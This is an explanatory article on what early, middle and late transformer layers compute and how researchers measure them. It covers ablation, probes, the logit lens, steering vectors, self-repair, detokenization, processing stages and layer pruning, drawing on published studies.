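# What Early and Late Transformer Layers Do, and Where to Intervene on Them

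## Layers, depth and three meanings of "this layer does that"

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these scores by passing the text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers that share the same design but become different through training. Layers at different places in the stack differ in what researchers can find in them, how much damage removing them does, and what happens when someone alters the numbers passing through them.

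Shallow layers are near the input and deep layers are near the output, though studies draw the line between them in different places. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Depth matters in practice because many methods for changing a model's behaviour act on one layer or a few, and anyone applying them to a backbone (the pretrained model being changed) has to choose which layers.

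A claim such as "layer 14 does refusal" can mean that a researcher can tell from the numbers at layer 14 whether the model is about to refuse a request, that removing layer 14 stops refusals, or that changing the numbers there makes refusals more or less frequent. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

### One layer, written out

For each token, the model keeps one long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. At any depth, the stream equals the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) plus everything the layers so far have added.

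A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information from one token's vector to another's, through several heads that work in parallel. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network inside the large one) then works on each token's vector separately. Write $h_{l-1}$ for the stream that enters layer $l$ and $h_l$ for the stream that leaves it:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad u_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$$

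$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(u_l)), \qquad h_l = u_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It comes before each sublayer, hence the name "pre-norm" for this design. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$$

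In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) give the same equations for the Llama and Qwen models they study, except that they number the layers differently. They call $a_l + m_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$ the layer's contribution. The final stream is the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions.

Most of the methods below depend on those plus signs. One can skip layer $s$ by setting $h_s = h_{s-1}$, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right length that contains everything from the earlier layers. In a plain chain of layers, that information could only have reached the next layer through layer $s$. To read the model early, one applies the final normalisation and $W_U$ to $h_l$ instead of $h_L$. One can also add a vector to $h_l$, as a layer does, and the later layers will compute with it.

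Each term in the sum depends on the stream that enters its layer, though, so skipping layer $s$ deletes one term and also changes the terms after it. Elhage and colleagues describe information as persisting in the stream until some layer actively deletes it, and deletion turns out to be routine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbours was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Unrelated random vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would almost never get below −0.1. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and appears only during pretraining. It is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Part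 of what a layer writes may therefore be gone one layer later, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why steering often needs very large added vectors.

### Methods for measuring a layer and for changing it

Ablation means removing a component and measuring what changes in the output. Ablating a whole layer is the skip just described. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, call it zero ablation because it sets the layer's contribution to zero. They suspect that residual connections are part of why models still work after it. For a single head or sublayer, researchers often prefer a milder change, replacing the component's output with its average (mean ablation) or with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation). The choice matters because later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training.

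Attribution divides an output among the components that produced it. With the final normalisation held fixed, a token's logit is a linear function of the final stream, which is the sum of the components' outputs, so each component contributes a share of the logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this share the component's direct effect. It excludes the component's effect through later layers, which an ablation captures. Other attribution methods use gradients to estimate how the output would respond to small changes in an input token or a component.

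A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to predict some property from $h_l$, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a noun is plural. High accuracy on new examples means the property is present at that layer in a form the probe can use. The model plays no part in the probe's training. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists this disconnect among its main limitations.

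The logit lens needs no training. It is the early reading from above:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The result is the set of scores the model would give if every later layer contributed nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reduces these scores to one number per layer, the share of prompts for which the lens's top token is the right answer. When the lens gives a poor reading, the answer may be absent, or it may be present in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models, the lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next token in more than half the layers. The paper's tuned lens first applies a linear map to $h_l$ and adds a constant, both trained separately for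 each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. It gives better predictions than the original lens at every depth, but it has to be trained first.

Steering changes behaviour while the model runs. One collects $N$ pairs of texts, $x_i^+$ showing the behaviour and $x_i^-$ showing its opposite, and averages the difference between their activations (the numbers in the stream) at layer $l$. During generation one adds the resulting steering vector back at the same layer, with a strength $\alpha$:

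$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i^-)\big), \qquad h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha\, v_l$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way, and too large an $\alpha$ degrades the generated text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version with many pairs. Each pair repeats the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so most of what the two texts share cancels out. The method takes the difference at the answer letter and adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. The token positions for extraction and injection can be chosen separately, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the position just before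 the answer for both.

The formula does not specify the layer $l$. Panickssery and colleagues chose it with a layer sweep. They steered at each layer in turn, with $\alpha$ at 1 and at −1, and compared the effects on 50 questions they had not used to build the vector.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and it can be restricted to chosen layers by freezing the weights of all the others. It changes the function that a layer computes, so its effect can differ from one input to the next, whereas a steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the text. The change also stays in the model. Fine-tuning takes more compute than making a steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, but less than five minutes on one GPU to make a vector.

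### Readable, needed, responsive

These methods turn the three meanings of "this layer does that" into three tests. A concept is *readable* at layer $l$ if a probe or a lens can recover it from $h_l$. A layer is *needed* if ablating it changes the output. The model is *responsive* at layer $l$ if changing the concept in $h_l$ changes the output. Whether a layer is needed depends on what that layer adds, while readability and responsiveness depend on what the residual stream contains at that depth, regardless of which layer put it there.

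A model small enough to work out by hand is enough to separate them. Its stream holds two numbers, a concept $c$ and an output $o$. For an input that has the concept, the stream starts at $c = 1$, $o = 0$, and for an input without it both numbers are 0. Layer 1 does nothing of interest. Layer 2 adds $c$ to $o$. Layer 3 adds $\max(0,\, c - o)$ to $o$, which is whatever $o$ still lacks to reach $c$. With the concept present, the possible experiments come out like this:

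| Change to the model | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Final $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Skip layer 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Skip layer 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Skip both | – | – | 0 |
| Set $c$ to 0 before layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $c$ to 0 after layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Skipping layer 2 alone doesn't change the answer, because layer 3 then produces it instead. Layer 2 is therefore unnecessary by the ablation test, even though it produces the whole answer in the intact model and attribution would assign the answer entirely to it. Skipping both layers would lose the answer, although skipping either one alone does not.

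Setting $c$ to 0 changes the answer before layer 2 but not after it, because layer 2 has by then copied the concept into $o$. A probe on $c$ would score perfectly at both depths, even though the value in $c$ after layer 2 is only a leftover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses "leftover" for information that stays in the stream after the model has finished using it. A logit lens that looks only at $o$ makes the opposite error, finding nothing before layer 2, the one depth where changing $c$ would change the answer.

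Responsiveness also depends on what one changes. The last row of the table covers an edit to $c$ alone. A steering vector computed after layer 2 as a mean difference would include both $c$ and $o$, since inputs with and without the concept differ in both there. Subtracting that vector would bring the final $o$ down to 0. So the same depth is unresponsive to one edit and fully responsive to another, and a report that steering "works at layer 20" is of little use unless it also specifies the steering direction.

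Real models show such gaps too. In Billa's tests, a probe identified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, therefore advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then test.

### Backup behaviour

Layer 3 of the toy model is an example of backup behaviour, or self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removal of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model through a mismatch between two measurements. For 1,209 factual prompts, they computed each sublayer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token and how far that logit fell when they ablated the sublayer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct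 effect, since ablation may also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

The ablations did less damage than expected because two changes in later layers partly compensated for them. Ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18, for instance, made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for this kind of compensation, since it might teach a network to tolerate gaps.

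Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text from the pretraining data. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token and the logit drops by only 0.2 without it, later components have repaired 0.3. In the toy model, layer 2 has a direct effect of 1 and removing it causes no drop, so the repair is complete. They found repair in several model families and sizes, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation and involved no compensating layer. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows slightly.

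An example from GPT-2 small shows how much a single ablation can miss. The task is to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three heads help the model predict "Mary", whose logit is 2.57 higher than the competing name's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in every component-by-component measurement on the intact model. Layer 3 of the toy model is such a backup, since it adds 0 until layer 2 is removed. The paper's remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed,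 and to rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranks a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. However, it requires knowing the main heads beforehand.

Whether backups are really dormant is in dispute. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models that judge statements true or false. They found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the verdict, weakened their signal in steps instead of deleting it, and tracked 81 units downstream. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a backup that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Straight lines fitted on three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. Most of these units were already pushing against the verdict in the intact model, so weakening the signal only reduced their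 opposition. The toy model's layer 3 also responds without a threshold: if layer 2 adds only a fraction $k$ of $c$, layer 3 adds the remaining $1 - k$. Unlike those units, however, it adds nothing when layer 2 is intact. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, all in the compensating direction. The evidence comes from two narrow tasks and holds only within the range of activations that occur naturally, so it does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

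On either account, a small drop in performance after skipping a layer may mean that the layer contributed little or that later components compensated for its absence. Comparing the drop with the layer's direct effect is a quick first check, and ablating the layer together with the suspected backups is a stronger one.

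## What early, middle and late layers compute

Researchers often describe the division of labour among layers in terms of stages, where a stage is a run of neighbouring layers that perform the same kind of computation. Several later studies build on the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed as a hypothesis after studying 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

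| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join word pieces and neighbouring words into units | Deleting or swapping layers does severe damage; attention stays close to the current token |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out properties such as a word's meaning in context | Probes improve while the logit lens stays uncertain |
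| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn those properties into candidate next tokens | The logit lens becomes more certain; "prediction neurons" appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove unlikely candidates | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs grow |

### The evidence for four stages

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each layer with its neighbour. Without retraining, the models typically kept 72–95% of their accuracy at picking the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, which were spread thinly over the whole vocabulary rather than concentrated on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models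 largely kept their predictions.

Removing the first layer damages the model, which shows that later layers need its output, but not that it assembles tokens into words (detokenization). Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the embedding because it converts token vectors into the form that later layers use. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike any it received in training.

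Attention heads in early layers put most of their weight on nearby tokens, and the focus widens with depth. Lad and colleagues also found that, in one layer 2 head of Pythia 2.8B, when the last four tokens of a text form a single word, the word's last token attends most strongly to its first. This pattern disappears when the last four tokens do not belong together.

The main experiment on feature engineering uses a probe to classify whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. The probe's accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. At those middle depths, the logit lens still returns a high-entropy distribution, which spreads probability over many tokens. So the middle layers hold information about meaning that has not yet turned into a prediction. But the probe is weak, with a peak accuracy of only about 60%, compared with 50% for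 guessing.

From around the midpoint, the entropy of the logit lens falls steadily and its predictions approach the final ones. Lad and colleagues looked for the cause in individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, so its direct effect on every token's logit is proportional to

$$w_{\text{out}}\,W_U$$

For most neurons these effects are small and spread evenly. A prediction neuron raises a few tokens far more than the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers a few far more than the rest. The distribution of effects therefore has a long positive tail for prediction neurons and a long negative tail for suppression neurons. In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and become more common with depth, until suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Each type makes up at most about 3% of a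 layer's neurons in GPT-2 and a larger minority in the Phi models.

Because this count relies on direct effects, it misses neurons that affect the output only through later layers. It shows the depth at which layers start to affect the output directly, but the model may begin computing the prediction well before that.

Lad and colleagues tested residual sharpening by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row (5, 5, 6, 6 and so on). This made the final distribution more concentrated when the block was in the second half of the model than when it was early. Doubling layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark performance, which a more concentrated distribution does not guarantee.

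Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that the curves are averages, so a particular token may follow a different pattern.

### From word pieces to words

Researchers have traced detokenization more closely than any other stage. A tokenizer may split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", and neither piece carries the meaning of the whole. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond to such compounds and introduced the term "de-tokenization", according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). That paper also finds signs of the process in a model's weights without running the model.

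In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested at which of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers a word becomes readable. They gathered 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple probe on the last piece could barely tell words from nonwords in the first few layers. Its accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. On the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, which suggests that it was not merely detecting common sequences of pieces, since those should have helped it there too.

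They then split one-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the residual stream at the last piece came to resemble the embedding of the whole word. It often did from layer 8 on, and at layer 15 the whole word was the closest match more than 80% of the time. The match rate then fell, possibly because the stream at that position was starting to represent the next token.

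The MLP sublayers were necessary. For words with a suffix, such as "eat" plus "ing", Kaplan and colleagues deleted only the MLP outputs that pointed to the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random made almost no difference. The deletion also made the model worse at using the word. When they split a country's name in two and prompted the model for its capital, accuracy fell from 88% to 74% with random deletions and to 41% when they deleted the outputs that carried the country's name.

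Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of the process in a single layer of the same model. They number layers from zero, so their "layer 1" is the second layer. They measure success by the cosine similarity, at layer 30, between the stream at the last piece of a split word and the stream the model produces for the intact word. Among the best-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top next token matched that of the intact word 78% of the time, against 24% in the worst-scoring fifth. For example, splitting "advanced" as "ad" plus "vanced" leads to sensible continuations such as "technology", while splitting it as "advance" plus "d" leads to "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

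To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, they built thousands of pairs of split words in which the model represents one word well and the other badly. In one set, the two words share their last piece. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" yields a good representation of the word (0.91), but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" yields a bad one (0.48). Both runs start with the same embedding at the last position, so any difference there must come through attention. In the other set, the words share their first piece, as in "fo" plus "lder" (0.94) and "fo" plus "od" (0.51). Attention then has nearly the same material to pass on in both runs, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

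The experiment itself is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and lets the second run continue. Busigin and Pinter copied single components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how closely the result resembled the successful word. If $s$ is that similarity, the share of the gap that a patch closes is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}$$

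Before patching, the similarity averaged 0.43 in the failed run and 0.95 in the successful one. For words with the same last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71. No other single component did as much at any layer. For words with the same first piece, copying that attention output closed just 1% of the gap, while copying the layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. On a comparable measure, the same attention patch closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

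Three attention heads account for most of the signal, and together they close 39% of the gap. Their output has a mean cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the embedding of the intact word, so the assembled word is not yet in the attention output. Deleting the MLP output of layer 1 lowers the similarity of a successful split from 0.95 to 0.78, and deleting that of layer 0 lowers it by about as much. Deleting an MLP output after layer 3 has almost no effect.

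How the MLP contributes is less settled. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as looking up the word in an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because the similarity rose smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. But scaling the output of a discrete lookup might produce the same smooth rise. Varying the MLP's input would be a better test.

The two studies point to different depths because they measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the stream to resemble the word's own embedding, and found the word in layers 8–15. The other study traced the decisive contribution to layer 1. By the end of layer 2, the stream at the last piece of a two-piece word contains enough for the remaining layers to get 80% of the way to the successful word, but that information takes several more layers to resemble the word's embedding.

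Longer words need more layers, but not in proportion to their length, since six-piece words reach the same 80% mark by layer 6. The intermediate pieces help by relaying the signal from the first piece. Architecture matters more than word length. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, but models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which lets attention use the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models with an older design, which learns a separate vector for each absolute position, needed five to ten. Neither model size nor total depth explained the difference. GPT-2 uses the older design, so an early-layer boundary measured on it may be too deep for a Llama model, which uses RoPE.

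Busigin and Pinter built a probe that predicts from layer 2 whether a split will succeed. Its direction is the difference between the mean activations of successful and failed splits, computed much like a steering vector. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in running text (AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.97). The task was easier than real use would be, because they gave the probe only the best and worst fifths of the splits. Every word in the study also exists as a single token, which the method needs for comparison, so it cannot test the rare names and technical terms that tokenizers really do split.

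### Where context and rules enter

Recent attribution work follows information over longer distances. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a wrong token that a model wrote where a specific other token would have put it back on course. The method distributes the difference between the two tokens' logits backwards, layer by layer, over the positions in the text. At the position where the model makes its prediction, each layer's share comes from that position itself, the start-of-text marker, and all other tokens.

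In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27, Tan and colleagues compared the position's own share with that of the other tokens. The position's own share averages 73% up to layer 8, then stays at 49–51% through the middle and late layers. The other tokens' share therefore rises at the end of the early layers and then stays nearly level, with its highest value, about 51%, in layers 9–18. The opening marker gains influence with depth, a known side effect of attention heads that place their weight on it.

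The largest changes from one layer to the next come later, mostly in layers 20–26. Middle and late layers can favor different tokens. In one case, a prompt told the model to repeat a request and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions. At layer 16, the evidence for the bracket more than doubled as information from earlier tokens reached the prediction position, and it briefly exceeded the evidence for "First". Additions at layers 18, 20 and 23 then made "First" the stronger candidate again.

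Tan and colleagues conclude that corrections should target the final six to eight layers, but they did not test this by intervening. A large change in a layer's attribution does not establish that steering that layer would work well. The layer averages also come from only 23 failures of a very small model. These were the harder failures, which attribution to the input tokens alone had not explained.

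Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model represents a rule separately from the words that express it. They wrote four-word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common ("cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil"). They trained a probe to identify the rule from a layer's contribution using one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. In Qwen3-8B, the probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, trained to identify the visible word, did worse there. Because the probe used each layer's contribution and not the whole residual stream, the result shows which layers write the rule to the stream.

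The same study ranked attention heads by whether they seem to combine information or merely preserve it, based on how the strengths of pairs of heads vary together while the model solves arithmetic word problems. Combining heads cluster in the middle layers and preserving heads towards the two ends. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the combining heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing heads at random reduced it less, and removing the preserving heads first reduced it the least. The overall pattern held in five models. The exact depth of the combining region depends on the method, since an analysis of only MLP outputs showed a gradual transition instead of a distinct middle region.

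These findings fit a sequence in which early layers identify the words, middle layers relate them to one another, and late layers determine the next token. They agree less well on where each stage ends. Lad and colleagues see predictions start to form near the midpoint, whereas the biggest shifts Tan and colleagues measured are in roughly the last quarter of the layers.

### Do the middle layers need their order?

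If stages had sharp borders, running the layers in the wrong order should severely damage the model's output, because a layer that turns features into predictions would run before the features existed. Lad and colleagues' swaps are only a mild test of this, because they exchange adjacent layers, which usually belong to the same stage. Half the models in that test were GPT-2 models, whose adjacent layers do not show the mutual correction that Patrawala and colleagues found in most other families. A layer that corrects its predecessor has nothing to correct if it runs first, so order may matter more in those families than the GPT-2 results suggest.

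In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025), Sun, Pickett and colleagues kept the first and last few layers of Llama 2 models in place and altered a block of layers between them. In separate experiments, they skipped the block, ran its layers in reverse order, ran them in random order, or gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs. The models' scores declined gradually as the block grew, and random order lowered them less than reverse order. In the averaging experiment, feeding the average back through the same layers several times recovered part of the loss.

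The losses were largest on arithmetic word problems and the ARC science questions, which call for reasoning, and smaller on tasks that depend more on the general sense of a passage. This would be expected if multi-step problems need some results before others. A model must work out two quantities before it can add them, but it can often choose a plausible ending for a story from features computed in any order.

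When Sun and colleagues replaced all the middle layers with copies of the central one, performance dropped faster than under any reordering. The middle layers therefore add different things to the residual stream, though they seem to share a format that lets each use the others' output even in an unfamiliar order.

Reversing the middle layers preserves much of the performance, even though it puts many prediction layers before the layers that supposedly prepare their input. This is evidence against a sharp border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. A gradual shift in the mix of work across layers fits better, and it also fits the neuron counts, which rise over many layers instead of jumping at one. A larger model may have a clearer division, since Csordás and colleagues report a change near mid-depth in Llama 3.1 70B.

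The results still support a distinction between the middle layers and those at the two ends. Sun and colleagues had to leave the outer layers in place for the rearranged models to work, and Lad and colleagues found the first layer indispensable.

Zhang and colleagues' interventions seem at first to contradict the robustness of the middle. When they skipped a layer while a model worked on a problem, skipping a middle layer changed the contributions of later layers more than skipping an outer one did. Their measure is the relative size of that change:

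$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the normal contribution of a later layer $l$, and $\bar\Delta_l$ is its contribution when layer $s$ is skipped. A large $D$ means that later layers compute something different, but the answer may stay the same. The difference could even come from later layers compensating for the skipped layer, as in self-repair. A middle layer can therefore strongly affect what later layers compute, even though skipping it often leaves the model's next token unchanged.

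## What breaks when a layer is removed

Skipping a layer can leave a model's prose fluent and still ruin its arithmetic, so a layer is only ever important for a particular score. For a model $f$ and a score $S$, such as accuracy on a set of questions, the importance of layer $l$ is the loss in $S$ when the model runs without it:

$$I_S(l) = S(f) - S(f_{-l})$$

These losses are hard to compare across tests, because guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and almost nothing on open questions. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, therefore measure how much of the model's lead over guessing disappears. With $r$ as the guessing score, and for a model that beats guessing, their measure is

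$$1 - \frac{\max(S(f_{-l}) - r,\ 0)}{S(f) - r}$$

If removing a layer lowers accuracy on a four-option test from 70% to 40%, the model has lost 30 points, or two-thirds of its 45-point margin over random guessing. This fraction is 1 when accuracy falls to the level of guessing and negative when the model does better without the layer.

### Removing blocks of deep layers

Much of the interest in removing layers is practical, since a model with fewer layers runs faster and needs less memory. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, looked for a run of $n$ neighbouring layers whose output resembles its input. They measured the angle between the stream that enters the block and the stream that leaves it:

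$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{l-1}\cdot h_{l+n-1}}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n-1}\rVert}\right)$$

They measured this distance at the last token of a text and averaged it over many texts. The distance is 0 if the block leaves the stream's direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns the stream by a right angle. They deleted the block with the smallest $d$, connected the layers on either side of it, and then "healed" the model with light fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

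Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. The blocks whose input and output differed least in angle were mostly deep ones, but the very last layer changed the residual stream a great deal and had to be kept. Deleting the deepest layers before the last one worked badly at first, but after healing (a short round of fine-tuning) it worked about as well as choosing the block by angle.

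After healing, the same models' error in predicting web text grew slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. Removing any number of layers made Llama 2 70B worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Gromov and colleagues inferred that shallow layers are probably critical for storing knowledge, while deep layers matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

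That inference has two weak points. A healed model shows what the remaining layers can learn to do without the block, not what the intact model used it for. The losses also depend on which layers are removed, and the angle by which a layer turns the stream predicts them poorly. Hinostroza and colleagues compared how much individual layers turn the stream with how much accuracy falls without them, over ten datasets. The correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo barely turns the stream, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average and lowered it to chance on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

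A small change can matter this much because later layers may amplify it. The same paper proves that for any dataset without duplicate inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong without the layer that changes the residual stream's direction least. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B by measured accuracy loss instead of by angle, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed. Part of the early damage on HellaSwag therefore came from deleting the wrong layers.

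### The same questions, scored differently

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without retraining them afterward, and scored MMLU in three ways. Two of the methods use likelihoods, checking which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability without having it write anything. Under both, only the earliest layers looked critical. The third method lets the model write until it reaches an answer, and under it, removing a middle or deep layer also caused substantial losses.

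The two kinds of scoring can give different results for the same model. Suppose that, after a layer is removed, the model gives the correct letter "B" a logit of 6, the other three letters 4 or less, and the word "The" 7. Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so it marks the answer correct. In free generation, the model writes "The" and has to continue from there, and the damage can cause further errors at every later token. Some of the loss under generation may therefore come from garbled wording or formatting rather than lost knowledge or reasoning.

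But removing layers doesn't always cause visible damage when a model has to generate text. Gromov and colleagues also had pruned versions of Llama 2 70B write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again held up across a wide range of pruning levels. The intact model scored only about 43% this way, against 69% when it answered directly, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

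Song and colleagues found that on HellaSwag, scored by likelihood, removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered standard accuracy by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a second accuracy measure, based on cross-entropy, by up to 0.5. Removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, the losses were smaller, at most 0.06 and 0.08, but they extended into the middle layers.

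Accuracy fell most in key-value retrieval, where the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing a later one left it nearly perfect. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, removing one of the first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.6, but removing layer 8 or 10 also lowered it noticeably. Removing a single attention head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 0.05, and only some heads mattered. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval is concentrated in shallow layers.

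A layer's importance varies between datasets even under a single kind of score. In tests by Hinostroza and colleagues, removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on the maths dataset MathInstruct but by only about 1% on the coding dataset CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. These differences don't appear in the angle-based score, under which much the same layers look unimportant on every dataset.

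### Which layers arithmetic needs

The effect of removing a layer varies most sharply between layers on GSM8K, which requires written solutions. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered the score especially far, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. They then removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. A few of these removals lowered the score by about 0.6 each, and most had little or no effect.

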